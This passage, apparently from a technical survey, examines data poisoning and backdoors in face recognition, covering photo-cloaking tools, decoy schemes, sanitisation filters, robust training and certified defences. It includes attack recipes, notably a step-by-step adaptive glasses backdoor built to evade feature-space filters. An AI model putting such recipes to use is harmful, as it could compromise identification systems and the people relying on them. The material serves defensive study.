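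The argument depends on a later recogniser being able to identify people in the old photographs. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues looked for a trend over time in ImageNet networks, because many of different ages are available. They altered pictures so that four networks from 2015 or earlier never included the right answer in their top five predictions. On the same pictures, a network from December 2015 included it 36% of the time, and one from October 2020 included it 86% of the time. The improvement was uneven, and these networks classified altered pictures instead of learning from them, so this is only indirect evidence about faces. LowKey's success against MagFace also shows that newer recognisers aren't always more resistant, though the company needs only one that is.

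### If the company doesn't adapt

The cloaks would keep working against a company that never changed its recogniser, but only partly. The unimproved network in the main experiment still recognised 23% to 45% of the protected users' pictures. Upgrading is fairly simple, since the company only has to run its stored photographs through the new network. A company that had kept only the embeddings couldn't do this, but it would have little reason to delete the photographs.

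A facial recognition system may also adapt to altered photographs unintentionally. Many users will have both altered and unaltered photographs online, because they forgot to alter a few or because a friend posted one. A network trained on both learns to give them the same name, much as it would if the mix were deliberate.

When a system searches for the nearest embedding, the unaltered photographs are a problem even without retraining. Alice's cloaked photographs may all be 1.3 away from a new picture of her, but if one unaltered photograph is 0.7 away, the search finds her. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a single unaltered photograph was enough to break the protection. Shan and colleagues had also found that, with a trained classifier, the protection rate fell below 39% once more than 15% of a user's photographs were unaltered.

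Temporary protection could still help someone who needs to stay unrecognised for a few months. But users can't test the company's recogniser, so they don't know whether they are protected even for that long.

### If many people take part

Most people already have unaltered photographs online and can't withdraw them. *FoggySight* (Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno, 2020) proposes that volunteers help hide those photographs. To protect a person, Alice, volunteers alter their own pictures so that the embeddings land near the average of Alice's embeddings, then post the pictures under their own names. A search for Alice then returns a list of volunteers, with her own photographs too far down to be noticed.

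When the volunteers had access to the recogniser, Alice needed two to four of these decoys for each clean photograph in the database. Without access, they needed more decoys and more visible changes, but with the right settings they cut Microsoft Azure's rate of correct identification to under 10%. The main experiments used 19 people with 50 photographs each. Evtimov and colleagues say the scheme needs more thorough testing before anyone deploys it.

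The scheme works by creating false matches, so a volunteer could become a suspect in Alice's place. Evtimov and colleagues therefore advise that no volunteer supply too many of one person's decoys. If the search returns 30 different people, nobody using it can reasonably be confident that any one of them is the right match.

Shan and colleagues suggest a version that needs no volunteers. The user opens a second account and fills it with someone else's pictures, altered to resemble the user's own in embedding space. The protection rate stayed above 87% when up to 31% of the user's photographs were unaltered, provided the user knew the company's facial recognition network.

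Radiya-Dixit and colleagues answer that a company can restrict its search to photographs posted before the first of these tools appeared. It could then still recognise anyone with clean photographs from before 2020, even if a collective scheme worked perfectly. This approach works less well each year, because the database leaves out people who first appeared online later, including most of today's teenagers. Decoys might help them for a while, but a later recogniser may correctly match the decoys to the volunteers who posted them.

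### The tool makers' replies, and the position in 2026

Shan and colleagues write that they are "under no illusion" that Fawkes is future-proof, and call it a first step. When they tested it against a recogniser trained heavily to resist small changes, the protection rate fell to 64%. A more visible cloak raised the rate back to 100%, but that helps only with photographs that have not yet been posted.

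When the University of Chicago's computer science department announced Fawkes, Ben Zhao, one of the researchers, expected short-term countermeasures. In the long run, he said, programs like Fawkes would "continue to have a significant role" in protecting people. In 2021 the department's news page described a "cat-and-mouse arms race" between the Fawkes developers and Microsoft's Azure. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues dispute this description. A better cloak protects only photographs that the company hasn't yet copied, so it can't fully make up for a better recogniser, as it would in an arms race.

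Emily Wenger, another of the developers, defends the tools on different grounds. She told MIT Technology Review, in an interview that UChicago CS quotes, that there will always be a gap between what the law allows and what people want, and that tools like Fawkes fill it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues think only legislation can fill that gap, and worry that trust in the tool will lead people to post photographs they would otherwise have kept offline.

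By May 2022 people had downloaded version 1.0 of Fawkes more than 840,000 times. None of the tests above used a recogniser newer than 2021, so they don't show how well Fawkes or LowKey protects against the systems of October 2026. The photographs those early users posted have since been exposed to more than four years of new recognisers. Without a test on current systems, it is safer to assume that a company holding those photographs can recognise the people in them.

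## Data sanitisation: finding and removing poisoned images before training

Data sanitisation means searching a training set for suspicious images and removing them before training the final model. It suits a developer who already has the photographs and can't check where they came from. The developer doesn't know the trigger, the target identity or even whether anyone has poisoned the data, so every filter relies on a guess about how poisoned images differ from clean ones, and fails when that guess is wrong.

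### Two filters that caught nothing

Chen and colleagues tested two simple filters against their own attacks on face classifiers. One filter, which counted the images under each name, failed because these counts already varied widely in the clean data.

For the second, they averaged all the training images, measured how far each image was from that average, and removed the furthest 5%, or about 30,000 images in a set of 600,000. The filter removed none of the poisoned images, neither the noisy copies of one face nor the strangers in faint glasses. Removing 5% at random would have caught about three of 57 poisoned images on average. Distance from the average image probably depends mostly on lighting and background, and a photo of a stranger in faint glasses is ordinary in both respects. The only thing wrong with such a photo is the name attached to it, which the filter doesn't check.

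### Comparing a label with its neighbours

A better filter compares each image's label with the labels of images that have similar features, as computed by a network. In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) find the $k$ nearest neighbours of each image in feature space and keep the image only if its label is the most common among them. Feature collision is easy to catch this way, because the altered photograph is labelled Bob but most of its neighbours are labelled Alice.

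On CIFAR-10, with 16 separate sets of 50 feature-collision images, the filter removed 799 of the 800 poisoned images and 0.6% of the clean ones, which is still about 300 clean images per set. In 102 tests of the convex polytope attack, each with five poisoned images among 500, it removed all 510 poisoned images and 4.3% of the clean ones. A filter that removes the images furthest from the centre of their own class did nearly as well on the polytope attack, but it removed only 395 of the 800 feature-collision images.

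In both experiments the features came from a network trained on clean data, which a developer may not have. The filter also works only if correctly labelled neighbours outnumber the poison. If Alice has 68 genuine photographs and an attacker adds 100 more of her under Bob's name, Bob's name wins the vote, and the filter keeps the poison and deletes the genuine photographs. Peri and colleagues recommend copying images in the smaller classes until every class is as large as the largest. Alice's folder would then be as large as Bob's, and because the poison is only part of Bob's folder, her genuine photographs would outnumber it.

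Goldblum and colleagues describe a related defence that relabels each image based on its neighbours' labels. This could keep genuine photographs in the training set when their only fault is a wrong name.

### Clusters in the poisoned network's own features

A developer without a clean network can use the poisoned one. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from the idea that a backdoored network gives Bob's name to Bob and to strangers in glasses for different reasons, and that the difference appears in its features. Activation clustering works as follows:

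1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Record the features from its last hidden layer for every training image, and group them by label.
3. Reduce each image's features to ten numbers, and split each group into two clusters with k-means, which assigns every image to the nearer of two centres.
4. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The last step is the hardest, because k-means produces two clusters whether or not there is any poison. The quickest test compares their sizes. In the experiments, clean classes split between roughly 50–50 and 70–30, while classes with 15% poison split 85–15. A slower but more reliable test retrains the network without the suspect cluster and checks which names it gives the removed images.

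Chen, Carvalho and colleagues poisoned 10% of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and their clustering method separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate. On traffic signs, with 15% or 33% of a class poisoned, they report 100% accuracy.

Those are large amounts of poison in simple pictures. In a folder of faces, k-means might separate Bob at 20 from Bob at 60 instead of poisoned photos from clean ones, and an 85–15 split would not be unusual. Retraining once for every suspicious folder would also take far too long with tens of thousands of people.

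### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give every image a score instead of dividing each class in two. For the images under one label, let $R(x_i)$ be the feature vector of image $i$ and $\bar R$ the mean of these vectors. The top singular direction $v$ is the direction, of length 1, in which the images differ most from their mean. The score is

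$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

The developer estimates the largest share of a class that could be poisoned. They then remove one and a half times that share of images from every class, starting with the highest-scoring images, and retrain the model.

For example, a class might contain 90 genuine images whose single feature has the value 0 and ten poisoned images where it has the value 5. The mean is 0.5. If each image's score is its squared distance from the mean, the genuine images score $0.5^2=0.25$ and the poisoned ones $4.5^2=20.25$. Discarding the 15 highest-scoring images removes all ten poisoned images and five genuine ones.

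Genuine photographs are never this uniform. If their values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the poisoned images have a value of 1 instead of 5, each poisoned image scores only 0.81, and about 33 of the 90 genuine images would score higher.

If the poison is weak, $v$, the direction of greatest variance, may also not point along the trigger direction. Suppose each image has two features, one that responds to the trigger and one that responds to head pose, with variances of 1 and 2 among clean images. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the images is poisoned and the trigger shifts them by $\Delta$ along the first feature, that feature's variance rises by $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$. Ten poisoned images out of 100 with a shift of 5 add 2.25, which brings the variance to 3.25. This is more than the 2 for head pose, so the filter measures images along the trigger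 direction. With a shift of 2, the variance is 1.36, and with a single poisoned image at a shift of 5 it is 1.25. In both cases $v$ points along head pose, and the filter deletes images of people photographed in profile.

Tran and colleagues prove that their method separates the two groups if the squared distance between their means is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of poisoned images and $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance within either group in any direction. This guarantee requires the means to be about 7.7 standard deviations apart with 10% poison, and about 24.5 with 1%, but the filter may also work at smaller distances.

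The filter worked well in its developers' own experiments, which added poison equal to 5% or 10% of one CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images. It removed all the poison in nine of the 16 tests in the main results. The worst result left 57 of 250 poisoned images, too few to plant the backdoor again. After retraining, the attack's success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a clean network. At the 5% setting, the filter removes about 3,750 images across all ten classes to catch 250 poisoned ones. Accuracy on clean images stayed at 92% to 93%.

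Subtler poison is harder to find. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that poisoned and clean features separate poorly when the trigger is a single pixel. Saha and colleagues tested the spectral signatures filter against their hidden-trigger attack, whose poisoned images carry correct labels and show no trigger. They specified which class was poisoned and let the filter flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes it found none of the 100 poisoned images, and in its best case it found almost half.

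### A guarantee, and what it covers

These experiments don't rule out a cleverer attack. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), instead calculate an approximate limit on the harm any attack can do once a filter is in place. They study two filters. One removes points outside a sphere around the centre of their class. The other removes points outside a slab, based only on their position along the line between the centres of two classes.

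Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of labelled images that pass the filter, and let $\varepsilon$ be the number of poisoned images divided by the number of clean ones. $L_c(\theta)$ is the average loss on the clean training images with weights $\theta$, and $\ell(\theta;x,y)$ is the loss on a single image. The trained weights $\hat\theta$ then satisfy

$$L_c(\hat\theta)\ \le\ \min_{\theta}\Big(L_c(\theta)+\varepsilon\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal F}\ell(\theta;x,y)\Big).$$

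This holds because training picks the weights with the lowest total loss on clean and poisoned images together. For any weights $\theta$, the poison can add at most $\varepsilon$ times the highest loss on any image that passes the filter. If some model has a clean loss of 0.05 and a loss of at most 2 on every image in $\mathcal F$, then 3% poison can raise the trained model's clean loss to at most $0.05+0.03\times2=0.11$.

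The guarantee extends to new images only if the training and test data are similar and the filter hardly changes the clean data. It also assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss, which is realistic for a support vector machine but not for a deep network. A more serious limitation for face recognition is that the guarantee covers only the average loss on ordinary images, so a network could satisfy it and still accept anyone wearing purple sunglasses.

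The guarantee is also much weaker if the poison can influence the filter. In a task separating handwritten 1s from 7s, the calculated limit on the error was 7% when the filter used centres that the attacker couldn't move. When the filter calculated its centres from data with 30% poison, an attack raised the error to 40%. That 30% was a share of the whole dataset, but an attacker needs few images to reach the same share of one person's folder. If the folder holds 68 genuine photographs, adding 29 poisoned ones makes it about 30% poison.

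According to *Defending SVMs against Poisoning Attacks* (2020), such filters also constrain an attacker less when images have many features. If 512 features each varied independently with a standard deviation of 1, a typical clean image would lie about 22.6 units from the centre. A sphere large enough to include it would also include an image that is average in 511 features and 22 standard deviations from the mean in the last one.

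### Poison made to pass the filter

In the two-level formula for poisoning, a filter only reduces the set $\mathcal C$ of images that the attacker can use, and an attacker who knows the filter's rule can optimise within that set. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang demonstrated such attacks in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), and found that a small fraction of poisoned data was often enough for them to succeed. Goldblum and colleagues describe attacks of this kind that place poisoned inputs close together so that none looks isolated.

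*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) adds that two inputs with similar representations can have very different gradients. This matters for gradient matching, where poisoned images need a particular combined gradient but can still have normal representations.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, designed backdoors to get past activation clustering, spectral signatures and two later filters, SCAn and SPECTRE, that also look for separation in feature space. Their attacker controls only some of the training data. For faces, the method would look like this:

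1. Put glasses on photographs of many people and file only half of them under Bob's name. The rest keep their correct names, so the network can't rely on the glasses alone and has to combine them with facial features.
2. Show only part of the glasses in each training photograph, choosing the part at random, and make them fainter than the real ones. The poisoned images then have less in common.
3. Wear the complete glasses at the door, where the stronger trigger makes up for the weaker training.

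They tested this idea on CIFAR-10 with 150 mislabelled images among 50,000. Each cell under a filter gives the share of poisoned images that the filter removed, followed by the attack's success rate after retraining. The figures are averages of three runs.

| Attack | Success without a filter | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible patch | 99.9% | 98%, 1.3% | 100%, 1.1% | 99%, 1.0% | 100%, 0.8% |
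| Faint blended pattern | 89.0% | 54%, 58.6% | 0%, 87.8% | 0%, 87.8% | 96%, 5.7% |
| Turner and colleagues' correctly labelled backdoor | 93.6% | 94%, 40.8% | 33%, 62.2% | 67%, 32.9% | 100%, 1.6% |
| Adapted blended pattern | 76.5% | 13%, 62.0% | 0%, 76.0% | 0%, 78.2% | 7%, 69.0% |
| Adapted patches | 97.5% | 10%, 93.1% | 0%, 97.5% | 0%, 97.5% | 0%, 94.8% |

Averages of 33% and 67% over three runs suggest that a filter caught everything in some runs and nothing in others. A developer who trains only once could get either result.

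The adapted attack depends on the correctly labelled images. SPECTRE removed 67% of the poison from the adapted blended attack without these images, but 7% when 150 of them were included. They also weaken the backdoor, whose success rate without a filter fell from 89.0% to 76.5%. More poison makes the attack easier to detect, and the filters began to work again at 1,000 mislabelled images. A better filter may be possible, because Qi and colleagues found that poisoned and clean images still differed somewhat when they drew the best boundary between them using knowledge of which images were poisoned.

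When none of the images were poisoned, spectral signatures still removed 15% of them and SPECTRE removed 1.5%. The other two filters removed none.

### When the trigger is a natural feature

If Bob really wears purple sunglasses in a tenth of his photographs and nobody else in the dataset wears them, a network may learn to associate the sunglasses with Bob, just as it would from correctly labelled poisoned images. An attacker could prepare an identical set of photographs, so no filter could tell from the images alone which set was the attacker's.

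Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, make this argument about image data in general. They pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats without changing any labels. The trained network then tended to answer "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. They also found triggers that nobody had planted, which leave a filter with no poisoned images to remove. For example, a network trained on untouched ImageNet data would answer "tennis ball" when they added a small ball to another picture. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) also reports small patches that act as triggers in models trained on clean data, including one about a fifth of the size of a comparable planted trigger.

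Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence must assume something about the clean data or the attack. One of the defences they compare, inverse self-paced learning (ISPL), assumes that training on poisoned images doesn't make the network more accurate on clean ones. The table lists the assumptions behind the main filters.

| Filter | What it assumes | What can defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
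| Image counts | Honest folders are similar in size | Naturally uneven folders |
| Distance from a centre | Poison looks unusual | Faint triggers, or enough poison to move the centre |
| Neighbours' labels | Correct labels outnumber wrong ones nearby | Small folders and large amounts of poison |
| Activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE | Poison separates from clean images in feature space | Correctly labelled images with the trigger |
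| ISPL | Poison doesn't help on clean images | Correctly labelled poison that does help |
| Khaddaj and colleagues' filter | The trigger is the strongest feature | An equally strong natural feature |

The last filter measures how much the network's answers change when one more training image contains a given feature. If $g_\phi(k)$ is the network's average preference for the labelled answer on images with feature $\phi$, when $k$ training images contain that feature, then the feature's strength is

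$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k).$$

The filter from Khaddaj and colleagues assumes that the trigger is stronger than any other feature present in the same number of images. A feature is strong if adding one more image that contains it considerably changes a network's answers on other images with that feature. For example, one more photograph of a rare dog breed changes the answers for that breed considerably, while another picture with grass in it changes very little. To estimate these strengths on CIFAR-10, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 networks on random subsets of the data, then removed the 10% of images with the highest scores. The table gives accuracy on images with the trigger, so a high figure means that the defence worked.

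| Poison, as a share of the dataset | No filter | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | ISPL | Khaddaj and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mislabelled, 1.5% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 20.2% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| Mislabelled, 5% | 10.7% | 10.8% | 13.3% | not reported | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| Correctly labelled, 1.5% | 75.6% | 82.8% | 85.4% | 80.7% | 85.9% | 83.7% |
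| Correctly labelled, simpler version, 10% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 52.3% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

SPECTRE has almost no effect in the first row, but it caught at least 96% of the poison from every ordinary attack Qi and colleagues tried. The two groups used different networks and triggers, and the other group poisoned 1.5% of CIFAR-10, or 750 images, five times as many as Qi and colleagues did. Each group was also presenting its own method. A developer can't assume a filter will perform as well on new data as it did in one published comparison.

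### What changes with faces

None of the feature-based filters above were tested on identifying faces, where there are far fewer images per class. A class in CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images, compared with an average of 68 per person in MS1MV2. Tran and colleagues' proof for finite samples requires a number of images roughly proportional to the number of features divided by the share of poison. With 512 features and 10% poison, that suggests thousands of images per person, though the exact number depends on an unspecified constant. With only 68 images, one or two odd photographs could determine the top singular direction.

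The assumption that the glasses are the strongest feature also looks doubtful. A large face dataset may contain thousands of people with about 57 photographs each, and each of their faces is a strong feature that appears in about as many images as the glasses.

In a face dataset, unlike in CIFAR-10, every photograph in a folder should show the same person, so a trusted embedding network can compare each photograph with the rest of its folder. If the network's error rates matched those of Deng and colleagues' network on IJB-C, the check would very probably catch all 57 strangers in glasses. It would also discard about 2.7% of genuine photographs, or roughly 158,000 in MS1MV2. Lookalikes would get through more often, and so might strangers whose glasses make their embeddings more alike. If the poison consists of 100 photographs of Alice, she may become the majority in Bob's folder, and the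 check would then discard Bob's own photographs.

A developer checking for photographs with the wrong name can remove them all without knowing whether each error was an honest mistake or deliberate poisoning, so honest label errors matter less for this check than they might seem to.

The trusted network must itself be trained on trusted data. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* points out that a developer with a large trusted dataset could simply train on that, and that an attacker may poison the trusted data too. A network good enough to check names needs less data than the final recogniser, so a smaller trusted set may be enough. But the developer still has to use that network to check the training images. In Chen and colleagues' VGG-Face test, the frozen layers were clean, but five noisy copies of one photograph still produced the planted error every time.

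Correctly labelled poisoned images would mostly pass the check because they really do show Bob. The check might catch a feature collision if it also makes Bob resemble Alice to the trusted network. A stricter threshold would catch more poison, but it would also remove clean photographs, which would tend to show people in profile, at an unusual age, or with sunglasses, scarves or heavy makeup. The finished system might then recognise people less reliably in those conditions. Removing photographs of people in glasses could also make the system easier to attack. Clean photographs of people in eyeglasses made Wenger and colleagues' sunglasses backdoor more selective, so without them, more pairs of glasses may set off any backdoor the filter misses.

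A developer can reduce these losses by having people review the flagged images. In Qi and colleagues' tests of ordinary attacks, SPECTRE wrongly removed about 0.2% of clean images. At that rate, it would flag about 11,600 clean images in MS1MV2, or roughly 200 for each of 57 poisoned ones. Reviewing them at the speed of Wang and colleagues' yes-or-no labellers would take under 12 hours. Spectral signatures had a 15% false removal rate on clean data, and at that rate the review would take about 870 hours.

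Wahida and colleagues use vision-language models, which process both pictures and text, to look for triggers in face photographs, and then add noise to neutralise them. This doesn't need a large folder of photographs for each person, and keeping the corrected photographs reduces the harm from flagging clean ones by mistake. Several of the photographs they list were judged clean in some checks and poisoned in others, so a single check would be unreliable. Even when a model recognises purple sunglasses, one photograph doesn't show whether Bob chose to wear them or an attacker added them.

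## Robust training: limiting what poisoned images can teach

A developer who can't find every poisoned image can limit how much the network learns from them. Robust training does this by changing the loss, the images, the gradients or the order in which the network learns. Some versions have a mathematical guarantee, but few of the experiments on robust training used faces.

### Ignoring the images that fit worst

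Shen and Sanghavi (2019), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, leave out the images with the highest loss. If the developer suspects that at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the $n$ images is bad, the aim becomes

$$\min_\theta\ \min_{S:\,|S|=(1-\varepsilon)n}\ \sum_{i\in S}\ell_i(\theta),$$

where $S$ is the set of images to keep. Training alternates between picking the images with the lowest loss and updating the network on those alone. A gentler version keeps every image but gives the worst-fitting ones less weight.

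ArcFace's margin loss is much higher for mislabelled photographs than for difficult but correctly labelled ones. A photograph of Alice labelled Bob might lie 40 degrees from Alice's centre and 90 degrees from Bob's, which gives a loss of about 80. A difficult but correctly labelled photograph, 60 degrees from its own centre and 80 degrees from the nearest other centre, has a loss of about 10.

Trimming stops working once the network has learned a trigger. If the network places strangers in purple sunglasses 30 degrees from Bob's centre, their loss is almost zero, so trimming keeps them and discards clean photographs taken in profile or bad light. The developer therefore has to trim before the network learns the sunglasses, but at that stage it hardly recognises anyone, and clean photographs have high losses too. Calculating the losses takes no extra computation, but trimming requires additional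 rounds of training and loses difficult photographs.

Deng and colleagues designed *Sub-center ArcFace* (2020) for the accidental errors in web photographs. It gives each person several centres, for example three, and measures a photograph's angle from the nearest one:

$$\cos\theta_{y_i}=\max_k\cos\theta_{y_i,k}.$$

Most of Bob's genuine photographs cluster around one dominant centre. Photographs wrongly labelled as Bob can cluster around another, where they no longer shift the dominant one. The developer then deletes the minor centres and any photograph more than 75 degrees from the dominant centre, and trains the model again.

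Deliberate poison could exploit the first of those training runs. Strangers in identical sunglasses might all cluster around one of Bob's minor centres, where the margin loss would pull them closer together. They would then match each other, which is enough for the insider attack to work, so the protection depends on deleting those images and retraining. It would also fail if the poison outnumbered the genuine photographs, as the 2,900 images in Le Roux and colleagues' smallest successful attack did. The dominant centre would then form around the poison, and the clean-up would delete the real person's photographs. Using three centres for each of 85,000 people also increases the last layer from about 44 million weights to 131 million.

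### Changing the images during training

Developers routinely crop, flip and recolour training images so that the network sees more variety. This broke a trigger that Turner and colleagues had placed in one corner of the image. But when Le Roux and colleagues randomly cropped and flipped their training faces, mislabelled images with a noise patch in one corner still planted a backdoor.

A stronger method, CutMix, pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and divides the label in proportion to the area. If a rectangle showing the poisoned sunglasses covers 20% of Carol's photograph, the result is labelled 20% Bob and 80% Carol. The sunglasses then appear with many names, which weakens their link to Bob. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) report in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* that such mixing helps in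 general image classification. It may work less well on faces, since a rectangle large enough to hide a pair of glasses also hides the eyes. CutMix adds little computation to training.

Geiping and colleagues train the network on simulated poison in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021). For each batch, the developer does the following:

1. Choose some images to play the attacker's target photographs, and others to carry poison.
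2. Alter the carriers slightly, so that training on them would make the network misclassify the target photographs.
3. Train on the altered carriers and the target photographs, all with their correct labels.

The network learns to classify the target photographs correctly despite the poison. A face search company that trains on its own cloaked photographs uses a similar idea. The method suits attacks such as feature collision and gradient matching, which rely on small pixel changes that a developer can imitate. Solid sunglasses are harder to defend against, because the developer would have to guess the object. Each adjustment of the carriers also takes another pass through the network, so five adjustments per batch would make training several times slower.

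### Clipping gradients and adding noise

Each image changes the network through its gradient, so another approach is to limit every gradient's length. Differentially private training, which researchers developed to stop a model from revealing its training data, clips each gradient $g_i$ to a maximum length $C$ and adds random noise to the total:

$$\Delta\theta=-\frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\Big)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right).$$

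Here $B$ is the number of images in the batch, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\sigma$ is the noise level. A mislabelled photograph with a gradient ten times longer than usual now has no more influence than any other image.

However, clipping doesn't change a gradient's direction, and the glasses attack works because many gradients point in similar directions. Suppose every second batch contains one poisoned image, and the clipped gradients of these images all point the same way. After 10,000 batches, they add up to 5,000 clip lengths. Random noise partly cancels out across batches, so at $\sigma=1$ it adds up to only about $\sqrt{10{,}000}=100$ clip lengths in that direction.

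Differential privacy guarantees, in its simplest form, that one image can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. For $m$ images the factor is $e^{m\varepsilon}$. If an impostor would match a clean network with probability 0.001 and $\varepsilon=1$, five poisoned images can raise this probability to at most 0.15. With seven, the limit exceeds 1, so it no longer guarantees anything. To keep the limit below 1 for 57 poisoned images, the developer would need $\varepsilon$ below about 0.12, which requires much more noise. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) describes the guarantees from differential privacy as statistical and limited to some poisoning settings.

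The noise is a bigger problem in a large face network. The last layer of a network that recognises 85,000 people has about 44 million weights, so at $\sigma=1$ the noise vector for that layer is about 6,600 times as long as the longest gradient that clipping allows for one image. The gradients of all 1,024 images in a batch can add up to at most 1,024 times that length. The developer would have to use far larger batches or accept a much less accurate recogniser, and must also calculate a separate gradient for every image.

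Clipping gradients and adding noise may help in practice even at settings too weak to give meaningful privacy. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* reports that such settings made several attacks harder. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) replaces the plain average of gradients with a method that limits how far a corrupted minority can shift the result. In experiments, this method stopped many existing poisoning attacks, with only a marginal loss of accuracy when there was no attack.

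### Removing what the network learns first

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) treats low-loss images as suspect, unlike trimming, which removes high-loss ones. A trigger looks the same in every poisoned image, so a network often learns it sooner than the ordinary classes. After a few epochs, the poisoned images may have the lowest losses in the dataset.

To widen the gap, the method first trains on

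$$\mathcal L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\operatorname{sign}(\ell_i-\gamma)\,\ell_i.$$

Once an image's loss falls below $\gamma$, training pushes it back up. Ordinary images stay near $\gamma$, while images with an easy trigger tend to drop well below it. The developer sets aside the images with the lowest losses, typically 1% of the dataset, and later trains the network to raise its loss on them while lowering it on the rest.

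One per cent of MS1MV2 is about 58,000 photographs. Even if the method found all 2,900 poisoned images, 95% of the photographs it set aside would be clean, and the network would also unlearn the people in them. Setting aside a smaller share would reduce the damage, but the developer doesn't know what share is right. The method adds little computation compared with training the network twice.

Le Roux and colleagues apply the idea to whole identities, which suits face data better. When they trained embedding networks from scratch, faces with the trigger typically began to match sooner than those of honest identities. They suggest that networks learn simple triggers faster than fine facial detail. Their Early Identity Pruning works as follows:

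1. During training, count how often the network predicts each identity correctly.
2. At batch 500, remove the best-predicted identity and all its photographs.
3. Reset the counts and remove another identity every 500 batches, until ten are gone.

The pseudocode selects the identity with the lowest accuracy, but according to both its comment and the text, it should select the one with the highest. This is presumably a misprint, and anyone copying the code would need to correct it.

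The method removed the poisoned identity early on all five network designs, and the attack's success rate was zero after batch 3,000. The trained networks performed about as well on ordinary faces as normally trained ones. Nine of the ten removed identities were not poisoned. At an average of 68 photographs each, the method removed about 600 clean images out of 5.8 million. Counting correct predictions takes almost no computation, and all ten removals happen within the first pass through the data.

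This is the most promising result here for embedding networks, but the paper's main text includes no test against an attacker who knows the rule. Such an attacker could spread the triggered photographs over more than ten names. They could also leave some triggered photographs under their correct names, as Qi and colleagues did, which might slow the learning enough to hide it.

The rule also requires an untrained network. In their main attack experiments, Le Roux and colleagues poisoned networks that had already learned from clean data. Such a network may recognise thousands of people before it learns the trigger, so the poisoned identity would no longer stand out.

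### Starting from a clean network

Another way to limit the effect of poisoned images is to train a network on trusted photographs, then let untrusted ones change only its last layer. Chen and colleagues did this in their VGG-Face test, which made some triggers harder to plant and one easier. The table compares the VGG-Face results with those for DeepID. Each cell gives the number of poisoned images and the attack's success rate.

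| Attack | DeepID, all layers trained | VGG-Face, last layer trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noisy copies of one photograph | 5, 100% | 5, 100% |
| Blended random noise | 115, 97.43% | 11, 99.86% |
| Blended Hello Kitty | 230, 95.70% | 1,154, 92.70% |
| Solid purple sunglasses | 57, about 90% | 230, 93.13% |
| Faint purple sunglasses | 57, over 90% | 1,154, 95.12% |

The clean layers did not protect against copies of one photograph. They give the copies almost identical features, so the last layer only has to learn to link those features to the wrong name. The two networks also have different designs, which may account for some of the difference.

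Clean data showed no consistent benefit against attacks with real glasses either. After training with 20 poisoned images, VGG-Face misidentified one of the five friends, wearing reading glasses, as the target from every angle, while 200 had not been enough to do this with DeepID. Chen and colleagues conclude that clean data did not help against physical attacks, although five people are too few to measure the effect well.

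An embedding system can benefit much more from a clean network because it needs no retraining. If the office installs a trusted network and enrols its staff without training it further, poisoned training photographs never reach the embedding. The office then depends on whoever trained the network, and an attacker can still tamper with enrolment and template updates.

### A guarantee from a thousand votes

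None of the methods so far, except differential privacy, says how much poison is safe. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain a number by making sure that each image can influence only one of many networks:

1. Add up the pixel values of each training image, and use the total to assign the image to one of, say, 1,000 groups.
2. Train a separate network on each group, with a fixed image order and random seed, so that the same group always produces the same network.
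3. Let all 1,000 networks vote on each new photograph.

Suppose 700 networks name Alice, 250 name Bob and 50 name other people. An attacker who adds one image corrupts at most one network. At worst, that network switches from Alice to Bob, which reduces the 450-vote lead by two. After 225 insertions the vote could be 475 to 475. Ties go to the person with the lower number in the list of names, so the system tolerates 225 insertions if that is Alice and 224 if it is Bob. In general, if the winner $c$ has $n_c$ votes, the safe number is

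$$\bar\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbb 1_{c'<c}\big)}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

where $\mathbb 1_{c'<c}$ is 1 if the rival $c'$ wins ties and 0 otherwise. Deleting an image also counts as one change. Altering an image counts as two, because it may leave one group and enter another, so 225 changes cover only 112 altered photographs.

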